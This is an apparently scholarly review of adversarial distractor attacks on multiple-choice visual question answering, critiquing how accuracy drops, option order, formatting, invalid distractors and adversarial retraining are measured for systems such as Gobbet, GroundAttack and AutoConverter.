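The number of questions determines how far a score must be from chance to be meaningful. If a guesser answers each of $n$ questions correctly with probability $g$, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{g(1-g)/n}$. With four options, that is 3.1 points on 200 questions and 0.2 points on the 42,031 test questions of Visual7W. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny scores 18.41% on GroundAttack's NExT-QA options when it isn't given the question. This is only 1.59 points below the 20% chance level, but on 4,996 questions that is 2.8 standard errors, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

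Accuracy near chance is harder to interpret, because it can also be an average of two extremes. A model that is always right on a quarter of the questions and always fooled on the rest scores 25% without guessing. This may explain MCB's score of 26.5% on Gobbet-base's options. Those options were nearly the same for every question, so MCB could have consistently rejected "Daylight" for some types of question and accepted it for others. Accuracy for each question type would help to settle this, but Lu and colleagues report only the total.

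A model that isn't given the question should score near chance, because it doesn't know what to look for, but a model that is given the question should score higher. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless treat closeness to random guessing as a success even when the model has the question, and take it as a sign that GroundAttack's distractors are "optimally confusing". Calling the results close to chance is also generous, since Qwen2.5VL-7B still gets about half of the five-option questions right on both benchmarks, while guessing would get a fifth. Moreover, both people and models would score at chance on a question with five equally good answers.

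A superficial feature such as option length can also push accuracy far below chance. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests models that produce text by refining many words in parallel instead of writing them one after another. On multiple-choice questions built from a bird dataset, LaViDa-L scores about 48% when the options are equally long. Its score rises to 96.6% when the correct option is longer than the distractors and falls to 11.5% when it is shorter. Reversing the order of the options changes these figures by only about two points.

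A generator that writes long distractors could therefore achieve a very large ΔAcc against LaViDa-L without choosing their content well. This sensitivity to length would be a weakness in the model, as "Shadows" was for RevisitedVQA, but the ΔAcc would reveal little about how the model understands images. Other kinds of model may be less sensitive to length. Reporting the average length of correct and wrong options is easy and would expose the problem.

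### Why transfer needs its own figure

Distractors that fool the model they were built against may have no effect on another model, or may even raise its accuracy. Averaging ΔAcc, the drop in accuracy, across models hides this. Gobbet-base has a ΔAcc of 64.7 points on RevisitedVQA (the model that supplied its rewards), 35.7 on MCB and −30.9 on TellingVQA, for an average of 23.2. Gobbet-warmup averages 20.8, so Gobbet-base is the better attack by this measure, even though it raises TellingVQA's accuracy.

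The averages change when they exclude models whose scores were used to train the generator. On the two models that remain, Gobbet-base averages 2.4 points and Gobbet-warmup 23.3. The 2.4 is a poor summary because it combines a large drop on one model with a large rise on the other. A report should therefore list each model separately and mark the ones that supplied scores.

GroundAttack has no such reward source, because SigLIP selects its distractors and is not one of the tested models. But one tested model, Qwen2.5VL-7B, wrote the captions that the distractors are based on. An attack report should therefore name every model that helped write, rank or filter the options.

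### What the order of the options does

Vision-language models read all the options in one prompt, so the order of the options can affect their answers, and an evaluation script can wrongly count a change caused by order as a successful attack. Order can't affect RevisitedVQA because it scores each option separately.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly when the correct answer comes first, 40% when it comes second, and 30% when it comes third or fourth. If the correct answers are spread evenly across the four positions, the model scores 40%. Now suppose a script lists the three generated distractors first and the correct answer last. Accuracy falls to 30%, a ΔAcc of 10 points, even if the new distractors are no harder than the old ones.

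Some models strongly favor one answer position. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) groups questions about spatial relations by the position of the correct answer and divides the lowest group accuracy by the highest. A ratio of 1 would mean that position makes no difference. LLaVA-family models have ratios between 0.33 and 0.67 and are always most accurate when the correct answer comes first. The Qwen models have ratios of 0.85 or above.

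Newer and larger models are more consistent, but every model tested changed some of its answers. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) gave 18 models the same questions with the options in six different orders. They also report a flip rate, but count an item as flipped if the model's chosen answer changes at all across the six orders, whether or not it was ever correct. Reordering the options produced flip rates from 9% for ChatGPT 5.5 to 79% for the smallest Qwen3.5-VL model, with an average of 36%.

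Two of the three datasets behind those figures contain only text. The third, MathVision, consists of maths problems with images. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on 29% of MathVision items, and Gemini 3 Flash on 35%. On the two text datasets, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on only 10% and 6% of items. The images may explain the gap, or MathVision may be harder, in which case more of the answers would be guesses.

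Some of these changes have nothing to do with order, because a commercial model can give different answers to the same prompt. To measure this noise, Paruchuri and colleagues sent identical prompts six times. For the two Gemini models on one of the text datasets, about 51% to 75% of the flip rate remained after subtracting the noise. They do not report a verified control of this kind for MathVision, so the share of the 29% that comes from order is unknown.

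Prompting the model to restate the material in a standard form before answering cut Gemini Pro's flip rate from 30% to 18% on medical text questions with reordered evidence. The same prompt left both rates on MathVision unchanged, so an evaluator can't count on a better prompt to remove the problem.

Other studies find that option order hardly matters. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, shuffled its options and found that average accuracy moved by only 0.33% and the ranking of models stayed the same. This is compatible with the high flip rates. If the correct answers are already spread evenly over the positions, a random shuffle moves some to better positions and others to worse ones, so it can add a lot of noise to the flip rate while barely changing ΔAcc.

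Reordering the options can still change total accuracy, especially on small test sets. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examines cases where a larger model does worse than a smaller one. On the jigsaw questions in BLINK, a visual perception benchmark, reversing the options raised the larger model's accuracy by nine points, which reduced the paper's measure of the smaller model's lead from 30 to 9. The larger model did not take the lead in any of the six cases that the paper rechecked.

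### Shuffling is not enough

Circular evaluation is a thorough way to control for option order. The evaluator repeats each question, moving every option along one place each time, until the correct answer has appeared once in each position. A four-option question therefore takes four prompts.

Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, used circular evaluation and then varied formatting that should not affect the answer. They labelled the options with capital letters, small letters, numbers or Roman numerals, put a colon, dot or brackets after or around each label, and separated the options with line breaks, commas or semicolons. They tested the resulting 48 formats on seven models and five datasets.

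The rankings often changed. In the worst case, LLaVA-OneVision went from second-lowest to first on one dataset, with a difference in accuracy of nearly 50 points. Much of this comes from how models split text into tokens. Some encode "(A" as a single token, so the bare letter "A" that the model is supposed to answer with never appears in the input.

Most formats lower accuracy less, but their effects are still large compared with those of some attacks. On V\*Bench, which tests perception of small details, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores between 72.65% and 81.71% depending on the format, and GPT-5.2-mini scores between 67.61% and 71.81%. By comparison, AutoConverter's distractors lowered average accuracy on MMMU by 1.1 points relative to human-written ones.

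The evaluator should measure clean and attacked accuracy with the same format, instructions and number of options. Clean accuracy should never come from a published table if attacked accuracy comes from a new run.

Rosenthal and colleagues also recommend testing models without any options. The models' rankings with and without options agreed only weakly to moderately, and on one dataset hardly at all. For distractor attacks, an open-ended run helps show whether the distractor caused the error. If a model says "golf" when asked to name the sport but picks "Baseball" from a list, the options have misled it. If it also says "baseball" without a list, the distractor only matched a mistake the model was already making.

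### When the wrong answer is right

Running the evaluation more carefully can fix all of these problems. Invalid distractors, which are labeled wrong but are defensible answers, are harder to deal with because someone has to judge the answers.

Suppose a model answers 65% of questions correctly. A generator then adds a second defensible answer to 20% of the questions, and on those questions half of the model's correct choices move to the new answer. The other distractors are no harder than before. Measured accuracy becomes

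$$0.65 \times (1 - 0.20 \times 0.50) = 0.585.$$

ΔAcc is 6.5 points and the flip rate is 10%, even though the model is as capable as before. In general, measured accuracy is $p(1-vh)$, where $p$ is clean accuracy, $v$ is the share of questions that gain a defensible alternative, and $h$ is the share of correct choices lost on those questions. If the generator supplies two defensible alternatives instead of one, and the model splits its choices evenly among them and the official answer, $h$ rises to two thirds and accuracy falls to 56.3%. If the new answer is better than the official one and the model always picks it, accuracy falls to 52%.

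The same flaw lowers a more accurate model's score by more points. With $v = 0.20$ and $h = 0.50$, a model with 90% accuracy loses 9 points and a perfect model loses 10. Every successful attack on the perfect model uses an invalid distractor, so as models improve, invalid distractors are likely to account for a growing share of apparent attack success.

Optimisation makes this worse because a generator that searches for options a good model rates as plausible will come across true answers, which such a model rates highest. Gobbet's penalty for paraphrases doesn't remove these answers, and GroundAttack even makes them more likely to be chosen because it favours options that match the image.

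Gobbet's showcase contains an example, the stormy sky for which RevisitedVQA picks "Cloudy". In their case study, Lu and colleagues write that "cloudy" describes the picture better than "stormy", and they offer this as evidence that the generator uses the image. But if "Cloudy" is the better description, the model improved its answer and the scoring program still counted it as an error.

A second case is less clear. The question is why a piece is missing, and the official answer is "Someone ate some". RevisitedVQA picks "To eat" from Gobbet-warmup's options. "To eat" doesn't quite fit the question, but it gives much the same reason.

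The result on the five published examples depends on whether an examiner accepts "Cloudy" and "To eat" as correct. RevisitedVQA gets two of the five right with the original distractors and one with Gobbet-warmup's. If the examiner accepts "Cloudy", the score under attack rises to two, so the attack has no net effect. If the examiner also accepts "To eat", the score rises to three, which is higher than with the original distractors. Five hand-picked questions are too few to estimate how common the problem is in the whole test set, but they show that it can reverse the sign of ΔAcc.

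(Human-written distractors can be invalid too. Two of the original wrong answers to the question about the missing piece are "It was removed" and "Someone took it", and both are arguably true of something that someone ate. Flaws of this kind lower clean accuracy, so ΔAcc depends on the difference between the two sets of options.)

Validity and difficulty are separate properties, as "Shadows" showed, and ΔAcc measures neither of them on its own.

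### AutoConverter's check of 2,400 questions

Zhang, Su and colleagues tried to measure validity directly. In AutoConverter, a copy of GPT-4o compares the distractors with the correct answer and scores the question from 1 to 5. A 5 indicates high confidence that only one answer is correct. If a question scores below 4, another copy rewrites the distractors, up to three times.

To check whether these scores were valid, six PhD students reviewed 2,400 of the 9,450 questions AutoConverter produced. They reviewed every question that scored below 5 and a sample of those that scored 5.

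| Automatic score | Questions produced | Valid according to the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 51% |
| 2 | 162 | 51% |
| 3 | 399 | 63% |
| 4 | 635 | 84% |
| 5 | 8,151 | 95% |

The score is useful, since questions with a 5 were valid far more often than questions with a 1. But about half of the questions with the lowest scores were valid, and 5% of those with the highest score were not.

Because the top group is so large, that 5% amounts to about 410 flawed questions, slightly more than the roughly 380 in the other four groups combined. A program that kept only questions with a score of 5 would therefore still keep about half of the flawed ones. The annotators reviewed 1,101 of the 8,151 questions in the top group, so the remaining 7,050 probably contain about 350 flawed questions. Zhang, Su and colleagues removed every question the annotators rejected, but these unreviewed flawed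 questions stayed in the benchmark, where they would make up about 4% of the total.

The annotators traced 59% of these errors to the original datasets, where the official answer was already wrong. Zhang, Su and colleagues estimate that, with correct official answers, AutoConverter would have introduced errors in only 2% of the questions with a score of 5. This matters when measuring an attack because a wrong official answer can distort both clean and attacked accuracy, whereas an invalid distractor distorts accuracy only on the version of the question that contains it.

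An ablation, which removes one part of a system to see what it contributes, provides the clearest evidence that ΔAcc favours invalid distractors. The figures are for MMMU, with accuracy averaged over four models.

| Distractors | Average accuracy (%) | Average automatic score | ΔAcc against human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 41.8 | 4.59 | |
| AutoConverter | 40.7 | 4.69 | 1.1 |
| AutoConverter without the refiner | 37.8 | 4.28 | 4.0 |

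Removing the refiner, the copy that rewrites doubtful distractors, lowers average accuracy from 40.7% to 37.8% and the validity score from 4.69 to 4.28. All four models do worse. Judged by ΔAcc alone, the attack would seem almost four times as strong without the refiner. No other ablation lowers average accuracy.

Invalid distractors may explain only part of the 2.9-point difference. GPT-4o sometimes misjudges which options are doubtful, so the refiner may also replace some hard but valid distractors with easier ones. A human check of the unrefined questions would separate the two effects, but Zhang, Su and colleagues don't report one.

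### What people score on the same options

Measuring human accuracy on the generated options is a simple way to test for invalid distractors. People who can see the image should still find the right answer. If they can't, either the question has become too hard for them or it no longer has a single correct answer.

Chao and colleagues measured it on both sets of options, and it fell from 88.4% to 84.1% with the borrowed distractors. If the whole drop came from invalid distractors, and people split evenly between the two defensible answers, about 10% of the questions would be affected. The same proportional loss would cost the model 3.2 points. It actually scored 13.7 points lower, so invalid distractors are unlikely to explain most of the difference. (The borrowed set also had more options, which complicates both comparisons.)

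Zellers and colleagues also measured human accuracy, but their figure of 91.0% is based on a majority vote of five, which can hide disagreement. If 60% of people prefer the official answer and 40% prefer a generated one, a vote of five picks the official answer 68% of the time. The individual choices are more informative. When several people independently pick the same distractor, someone should check whether it is true.

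The workers in *Understanding ME?* did better on checked questions than on unchecked ones. Human experts scored 91.7% on AutoConverter's benchmark, but only after annotators had removed the flawed questions they found.

Lu and colleagues did not measure human accuracy on Gobbet's distractors. They present it as a strength that two options in their opening example, "A mirror" and "Lights", are very confusing for people as well as models. Without human answers, nobody can tell whether such options are difficult wrong answers or correct answers. GroundAttack has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues list the lack of human studies among their limitations and say they relied on manual inspection.

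### The figures a credible report needs

A reader who wants to know whether a distractor attack worked needs at least the following:

- Clean and attacked accuracy on the same questions, with the same prompt format and number of options, along with the chance level and the number of questions.
- The number of answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right. These give both ΔAcc and the flip rate, and the same counts for reordered original options give the baseline.
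- Results for each model separately, including at least one that took no part in writing, scoring or selecting the distractors.
- Accuracy averaged over several option orders, with the spread between them.
- Accuracy on distractors from the same source that nobody selected for difficulty, such as GroundAttack's random candidates.
- Human accuracy on the original and the generated options, preferably from the same group of people, and the share of generated options that reviewers judged to be wrong answers.
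- Clean and attacked accuracy on only those questions whose options passed that review.

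## Does training on generated distractors restore accuracy?

Lu and colleagues also retrained two of their three VQA models using Gobbet's distractors as wrong answers, then tested them on both human-written and generated options. Both models did much better on generated distractors than before, but worse on the original questions, one of them by a lot. There are signs that both learned to recognise Gobbet's output.

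### The retraining experiment

Lu and colleagues made two training sets, changing only the distractors in the training questions. In one, every question has distractors generated by Gobbet-warmup, the variant that had lowered the accuracy of all three models. In the other, half the questions have these generated distractors and the rest keep their human-written ones. The team trained MCB and RevisitedVQA from scratch on each set, but left out TellingVQA because it learns from correct answers alone.

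The baselines are models trained on the original distractors. They are apparently the same models as in the attack experiments, since all four accuracies match. The table gives clean and attacked accuracy in percent, and changes from the baselines in percentage points.

| Model | Training distractors | Clean | Attacked | Change, clean | Change, attacked | ΔAcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCB | Original | 62.2 | 37.5 | | | 24.7 |
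| MCB | Generated | 43.9 | 79.7 | −18.3 | +42.2 | −35.8 |
| MCB | Half and half | 61.1 | 65.4 | −1.1 | +27.9 | −4.3 |
| RevisitedVQA | Original | 64.8 | 49.1 | | | 15.7 |
| RevisitedVQA | Generated | 39.8 | 78.8 | −25.0 | +29.7 | −39.0 |
| RevisitedVQA | Half and half | 55.0 | 75.2 | −9.8 | +26.1 | −20.2 |

Training only on generated distractors more than doubles MCB's accuracy under attack, but both models lose much of their clean accuracy. Mixed training keeps most of the gain and reduces clean accuracy less.

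(It is not entirely clear what the mixed set contains. The text calls it a union of original and augmented data, but the explanation of the figure says that generated distractors replace the original ones for 50% of questions. A union would keep all 69,817 original training questions, while replacement would leave human-written distractors on only about 35,000. In that case, some of the lost clean accuracy may simply come from having fewer human-written distractors to learn from. Training a model on those 35,000 questions alone would show how much, but the paper has no such run.)

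### What the defence costs

Lu and colleagues summarize the effect of mixed training as a 1.1% drop on the original distractors and a 27.9% improvement on the generated ones, but both figures are for one model, MCB. RevisitedVQA gained almost as much on the generated distractors, 26.1 points, but lost 9.8 points on the original ones, about nine times MCB's loss. Lu and colleagues also call 27.9 the highest improvement, which is true only for mixed training. MCB gained 42.2 points when trained on generated distractors alone.

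Neither model improved on the original questions, although the abstract of an earlier version makes the gain sound general by describing it as an improvement of 27% "for the multichoice VQA task".

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often a model will face generated distractors. Suppose they appear in a share $t$ of its questions. Retraining then raises overall accuracy if

$$t > \frac{\text{clean loss}}{\text{clean loss} + \text{attacked gain}}.$$

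For mixed training, the threshold is about 4% for MCB (1.1/29.0) and about 27% for RevisitedVQA (9.8/35.9). Training on generated distractors alone beats mixed training only if they appear in more than 55% of questions for MCB and more than 81% for RevisitedVQA. These thresholds assume that all generated distractors come from Gobbet-warmup, the only kind the experiment measured.

MCB's threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on a loss of only 1.1 points. With about 42,000 test questions, the choice of questions is unlikely to explain a difference of that size. But two training runs of the same model can also differ, and Lu and colleagues report no repeated runs. (*MoGround*, which fine-tunes vision-language models against misleading captions, gives averages over four runs.)

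Published results for RevisitedVQA show roughly how much implementations can vary. On the original distractors, Jabri and colleagues report 67.1%, Chao and colleagues 65.7% with a nearly identical model, and Lu and colleagues 64.8%. Image features and training settings may explain the differences. They matter here too, because Lu and colleagues don't say that they retrained the comparison models alongside the new ones, so any difference in set-up would count as an effect of the distractors. MCB's true loss on the original distractors could therefore be zero or a few points, but RevisitedVQA's 9.8-point loss is harder to explain this way.

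The experiment also tests only one mixing ratio. A training set with 10% or 25% generated distractors might have preserved more of RevisitedVQA's clean accuracy while still giving it much of the same robustness.

### Why training on generated distractors alone hurts

A model trained on wrong answers learns what wrong answers look like in its training data. Gobbet draws its wrong answers from a pool of 1,516 phrases, whereas Chao and colleagues count 19,503 different correct answers in the Visual7W training set, so most possible answers can never appear as a generated distractor.

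The training set needs 209,451 distractors, so each phrase in the pool appears as a wrong answer 138 times on average. If the pool covers about two thirds of the correct answers, as the answer counts by Zhu and colleagues suggest, each phrase is also the correct answer about 31 times. By this rough calculation, phrases from the pool would be correct in about 18% of their appearances, compared with 100% for phrases from outside it.

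In the original data, correct answers appear too rarely as distractors, so a common phrase is likely to be correct. A model trained on generated distractors can learn the opposite pattern, rejecting common phrases and choosing rare ones. This fails on the original test questions, where people wrote the distractors and often used rare phrases too.

The published examples suggest that the wording can also reveal the answer. For the question about the missing piece, the correct answer is "Someone ate some", while the generated distractors are "To eat", "To cook" and "For display". A model could learn to choose the full sentence. In the original version, the distractors "It was removed" and "Someone took it" are also full sentences, so this clue doesn't identify the correct answer.

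Similarly, "Green and yellow" is the only option that names two colours; the distractors are "Blue", "Legs" and "Orange". The options for the cow question are one digit and three number words, although this clue disappears if the software first converts digits to words, as Chao and colleagues' software does. In three of the five published examples, the form of the options can reveal the answer without the image.

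After training on generated distractors, RevisitedVQA scores only 39.8% on the original questions, even though it receives the image, the question and all the options. The version that Jabri and colleagues trained on the original options alone scores 52.9%, and Chao and colleagues' frequency rule scores 48.73%.

The original models benefited from shortcuts in the human-written distractors. A model that stops using those shortcuts will score lower even if it understands the images just as well, which probably explains some of the lost accuracy. But a model that had become good at matching answers to images and questions should still have scored well above 39.8%.

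Jabri and colleagues offer a useful comparison. They trained their full model on another VQA dataset, with different questions and distractors, and it scored 53.8% on Visual7W instead of 67.1%. That is a loss of 13.3 points. Lu and colleagues kept the questions and changed only the distractors, yet RevisitedVQA lost 25.0. The kind of wrong answers in training can evidently matter as much as the questions themselves. (Even the number of options can matter. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, text-only language models did worse when they trained with one number of options and faced another in the test.)

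### Why mixed training costs one model more

Mixed training combines human-written distractors with Gobbet's, which gives RevisitedVQA conflicting evidence about common phrases. Common phrasing suggests that an option is correct when the distractors are human-written, but wrong when they are Gobbet's. RevisitedVQA scores each option separately, so it cannot determine which kind of distractors a question has.

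MCB combines the options before it produces its scores, so in principle it could learn to detect when three options look like Gobbet's output and apply a different rule to those questions. This might explain why it lost only 1.1 points of clean accuracy. It would also make MCB's robustness fragile, because MCB might not detect distractors from a new generator. But the two models differ in too many ways for this explanation to be more than a guess.

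Training can improve accuracy under attack without reducing clean accuracy, at least on related problems. Huynh and colleagues trained a vision-language model to give consistent answers with and without irrelevant extra images. With five extra images, its accuracy was on average 16 points higher than the baseline's, and its performance on single images did not decline.

### Better under attack than before

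Mixed training more than restores the accuracy lost on generated distractors, making the harder set of questions the easier one. After retraining, MCB scores 65.4% on generated distractors, compared with the original MCB's 62.2% on human-written ones. For RevisitedVQA, the figures are 75.2% and 64.8%.

Lu and colleagues present the gains as evidence of more robust models and don't discuss this reversal, which has at least two possible interpretations.

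The favourable interpretation is that the models learned finer distinctions. A model can reject many human-written distractors from a rough impression of the scene. It needs more than that to distinguish golf from baseball and tennis, and training on such options may teach it to do so. After that, the generated questions could well be easier than the original ones, because some of Gobbet's options are poor, such as "Legs" for a question about two colours.

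The other possibility is that the models learned Gobbet's habits. Suppose a third of the correct answers lie outside the pool. A program that always picks the option from outside the pool, and guesses when there is none, would score

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 50\%$$

on the generated questions, without the image or the question. Now give the original RevisitedVQA the same trick, and assume that it keeps its attacked accuracy of 49.1% whenever the correct answer is in the pool. Its total rises to about 66%. For MCB, the same calculation gives about 58%.

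Knowing the pool could thus account for up to 17 of RevisitedVQA's 26.1 points and 21 of MCB's 27.9, without either model understanding images any better. These are upper estimates, because a real model would not learn the pool perfectly, especially from a training set in which half the distractors come from people. But networks of this kind do learn such patterns. When Chao and colleagues added six distractors drawn with equal probability from the list of distinct correct answers, a model given only the options scored 39.6%, compared with 10% by chance. Drawing them in proportion to how often each answer is correct removed this clue.

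Gobbet is also predictable because its choices depend only on the image and the question, both of which the retrained models receive. RevisitedVQA even has nearly the same architecture as the generator. It could learn to predict which phrases Gobbet would propose and then reject them.

The results for models trained only on generated distractors favour this second interpretation. If these models had learned to make finer distinctions, that skill should have helped them with human-written distractors, which were easier for the original models. Instead, they score about 79% on Gobbet's options and 40% to 44% on the human-written ones.

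Chao and colleagues' results suggest the same. When Lu and colleagues trained and tested RevisitedVQA on Gobbet-warmup's distractors, it reached 78.8% accuracy. Chao and colleagues trained and tested nearly the same network on answers borrowed from similar questions, which also tend to be the right kind of answer, and it reached only 57.6%. Both tests use the same dataset and have four options. Borrowed answers come from the full range of correct answers, so they offer fewer clues about their origin.

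In the earlier version of the paper, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their generated options are "less diverse" and mention a "lingering concern of over-fitting". They don't connect either caveat to the retraining results, and the final version omits both.

Training on invalid distractors can raise attacked accuracy while making the model worse at describing what it sees. If the training data marks "Cloudy" as a wrong answer to a question about a stormy sky, the model learns to reject a description that may be true. When Gobbet offers "Cloudy" again in the test, rejecting it counts as robustness.

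Habits probably explain much of the gain, but the evidence for this is stronger in models trained only on generated distractors than in those trained on a mix. The mixed models also learned from human-written distractors, so their clean accuracy no longer tests them on an unfamiliar kind of distractor.

### How to tell the two explanations apart

The simplest control is to train a version of RevisitedVQA on the mixed data with only the options as input, then test it on Gobbet's distractors. A score near 25% would mean the options alone contain few clues, while a score of 60% would mean most of the apparent robustness requires no understanding of the image. Training versions with only the image or only the question hidden would help identify subtler shortcuts. Lu and colleagues report none of these tests.

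An even easier test would require no new training, only splitting the existing results by whether the correct answer is in the pool. If the retrained models rely on the pool, they should be much more accurate on questions whose correct answer is outside it.

Distractors from a different generator would test whether the skill is general. Lu and colleagues had four other sets, from Gobbet-base and their three baselines, but they report the retrained models' accuracy only on the original options and those from Gobbet-warmup. Most of the baseline sets were easy for the original models, which makes them imperfect tests, but Adversarial Matching had lowered MCB's accuracy from 62.2% to 51.3%. Higher accuracy on that set after mixed training would have been evidence that the benefit extends beyond Gobbet.

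Gobbet-base would be an especially informative test of the retrained RevisitedVQA, because before retraining the model chose Gobbet-base's phrases about shadows and daylight on nearly every question. Gobbet-warmup's distractors for the counting question are numbers, so they don't teach the model that "Daylight" is a bad answer to "How many?", and it may well still make this mistake after retraining.

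### Attacking the retrained model

The attacked accuracies in the table come from a generator trained to fool the old RevisitedVQA, so its distractors weren't designed to exploit weaknesses in the hardened model. An adaptive attack does this by rebuilding the distractors against the hardened model.

The following invented scores show why this matters. The question is again what sport people are playing, and the correct answer is "Golf".

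| Option | Score before retraining | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Golf | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Baseball | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Soccer | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Tennis | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Frisbee | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Daylight | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Gobbet-warmup uses "Baseball", "Soccer" and "Tennis" as distractors. The old model picks "Baseball", and the retrained model picks the correct answer, "Golf", so accuracy under this attack improves. But retraining lowered only the scores of the phrases that Gobbet-warmup had used. An attacker who queries the retrained model will find that "Frisbee" and "Daylight" still score higher than "Golf".

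An adaptive attack on RevisitedVQA doesn't need a generator, because the attacker can score the whole pool for each question. The model's worst-case accuracy for the pool is the share of questions on which the correct answer outscores every wrong answer in it. Computing this on the standard test set would take about 64 million scores, which is feasible for a network this small. Gobbet-base had already brought the old model's accuracy down to 0.01%, so the old model's worst-case accuracy can't have been higher than that, assuming Gobbet-base's options were all wrong answers. If mixed training raised worst-case accuracy to, say, 40%, that would be impressive, even though it is far below the 75.2% in the table. If it stayed near zero, the retraining would only have protected the model from one generator.

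People would have to review at least a sample of the successful attacks, because some of the highest-scoring phrases would be true answers.

MCB is harder to test this way because its answer can depend on the combination of options, and the pool contains about 580 million possible sets of three. An attacker would have to train a new generator on the retrained MCB's scores. The warmup could weaken this attack and make MCB look more robust than it is, because the generator would again start by learning correct answers and might settle on similar distractors. The evaluator should therefore also run the attack without warmup, and run it by continuing to train the old generator against the retrained MCB.

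Such tests matter for other defences too. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) notes that FARE, an earlier defence that trains image encoders on altered images, provides only limited robustness.

In their case study, Lu and colleagues write that a model becomes more robust when "the next round of training" uses the weaknesses Gobbet finds. They report one round of retraining and do not report a new attack on the retrained models.

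## Does the robustness carry over to distractors from another source?

The available experiments suggest that the robustness carries over only in part. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a text model on wrong options that a program had copied from the passage, then tested it on wrong options written by a language model. This training raised accuracy on the language model's options by 4.4 percentage points, while training directly on options of that kind raised it by 17.6.

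Lu and colleagues do not report testing their retrained models on distractors from another source. The closest evidence for visual questions comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained on synthetic distractors for VCR, the dataset of questions about movie scenes. Their models improved a little on every test, including the original questions.

### Contrasting answers within one question

Wang and colleagues created their training data with the same procedure as their test variants, in which ChatGPT wrote the new distractors. They gave each training question a new correct answer, three new distractors and two edited images. One image was missing objects irrelevant to the question and answer, and the other was missing the objects the answer depended on. A second network filled the gaps with plausible background. The original questions stayed in the training set.

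Most of this material fits into ordinary training, in which the model learns to give the correct option the highest probability. The image without its key objects doesn't fit, because none of the options is right for it any more. Wang and colleagues therefore add a contrastive loss, which compares good and bad versions of the same question:

$$L_{\text{answers}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\Phi(z, z_p)/\tau)}{\exp(\Phi(z, z_p)/\tau) + \exp(\Phi(z, z_n)/\tau)}$$

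Here $z$ represents the image and question, $z_p$ the same pair together with a correct answer, and $z_n$ the same pair together with a synthetic distractor. $\Phi$ measures how similar two of these vectors are, and a smaller $\tau$ makes differences in similarity count for more. (The paper calls $\Phi$ a cosine distance, but minimising the loss would then pull wrong answers closer, so it must be a similarity.)

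As an invented example, let $\tau$ be 0.1 and let the correct answer have a similarity of 0.8. A distractor with a similarity of 0.2 produces a loss of 0.002, while one with a similarity of 0.7 produces a loss of 0.31. Training therefore concentrates on the distractors that the model can barely separate from the correct answer. This also makes invalid distractors harmful, because a distractor that is actually true will often have a high similarity, and training then lowers that similarity.

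A second contrastive loss keeps the question and answer fixed and compares images. The original image and the one without irrelevant objects should match the question and answer, and the one without the key objects should not. The total is

$$L = \delta_1 L_{\text{ordinary}} + \delta_2\,(L_{\text{answers}} + L_{\text{images}}),$$

where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are weights. The next table gives accuracy in percent before and after this training, with the change in points.

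| Test questions | VL-BERT | UNITER | VILLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCR validation | 75.51 → 77.33 (+1.82) | 76.72 → 78.23 (+1.51) | 78.28 → 78.89 (+0.61) |
| Names and pronouns swapped | 71.13 → 74.26 (+3.13) | 73.84 → 76.81 (+2.97) | 75.43 → 76.80 (+1.37) |
| Selected questions | 72.84 → 76.12 (+3.28) | 74.99 → 77.36 (+2.37) | 77.01 → 77.75 (+0.74) |
| Variants of selected questions | 70.46 → 73.72 (+3.26) | 72.48 → 74.74 (+2.26) | 74.05 → 75.38 (+1.33) |

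(These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text has slightly different values for VILLA, including a gain of 1.26 points on the selected questions.)

Clean accuracy rises for all three models, whereas it fell by 1 to 25 points for the models that Lu and colleagues retrained. Keeping every original question in the training set probably helps. The variety of the synthetic answers probably helps too, because ChatGPT can write any sentence, while Gobbet can only choose from 1,516 phrases.

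None of the four tests uses distractors from an unfamiliar generator. The same procedure produced the variants and the training data, so a gain on the variants could reflect familiarity. The selected questions are ordinary VCR questions that models could not solve from partial inputs, and they keep VCR's usual distractors. Only the pronoun test comes from another group, Ye and Kovashka, and it rewords existing options without adding new wrong answers.

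VL-BERT and UNITER improved by almost exactly the same amount on the variants as on the selected questions. This suggests that they learned something more general, because they should have improved much more on the variants if they had mainly learned patterns specific to the synthetic data. But the variants are still harder than the selected questions by about 2.4 points for VL-BERT and 2.6 for UNITER, almost the same gaps as before, so the training made both models better at VCR without making them less sensitive to synthetic changes.

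After training on adversarial distractors, the models were less sensitive to pronouns. VL-BERT lost 3.1 points when names and pronouns were swapped, down from 4.4, and UNITER lost 1.4, down from 2.9. The models seem to depend less on words that the correct answer shares with the question.

All these effects are small because the tests are mild. The variants lower the original models' accuracy by 2 to 3 points, whereas Gobbet-warmup's distractors lower MCB's by almost 25. It is unknown whether the same training would protect a model from a strong attack.

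### What the distractors contribute

Wang and colleagues also added the ingredients one at a time, which makes it possible to separate text from images. Each row of the table adds something to the row above, except the last, which uses edited images without any new text. The figures are accuracies in percent. (The paper labels the model as UNITER, but the first and last steps match VL-BERT's results exactly.)

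| Training | Validation | Selected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 75.51 | 72.84 |
| + new correct answers | 75.80 | 73.05 |
| + new distractors | 76.23 | 73.69 |
| + contrastive loss for answers | 76.85 | 74.46 |
| + images without irrelevant objects | 76.93 | 75.08 |
| + images without key objects, with contrastive loss | 77.33 | 76.12 |
| Edited images only, with contrastive loss | 76.88 | 75.03 |

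The new distractors add 0.43 points on the validation questions and 0.64 on the selected ones. There are about 2,700 selected questions, so 0.64 points is about 17 questions, and two training runs of the same model could easily differ by that much. Adding the contrastive loss, with the same text, gains another 0.62 and 0.77 points.

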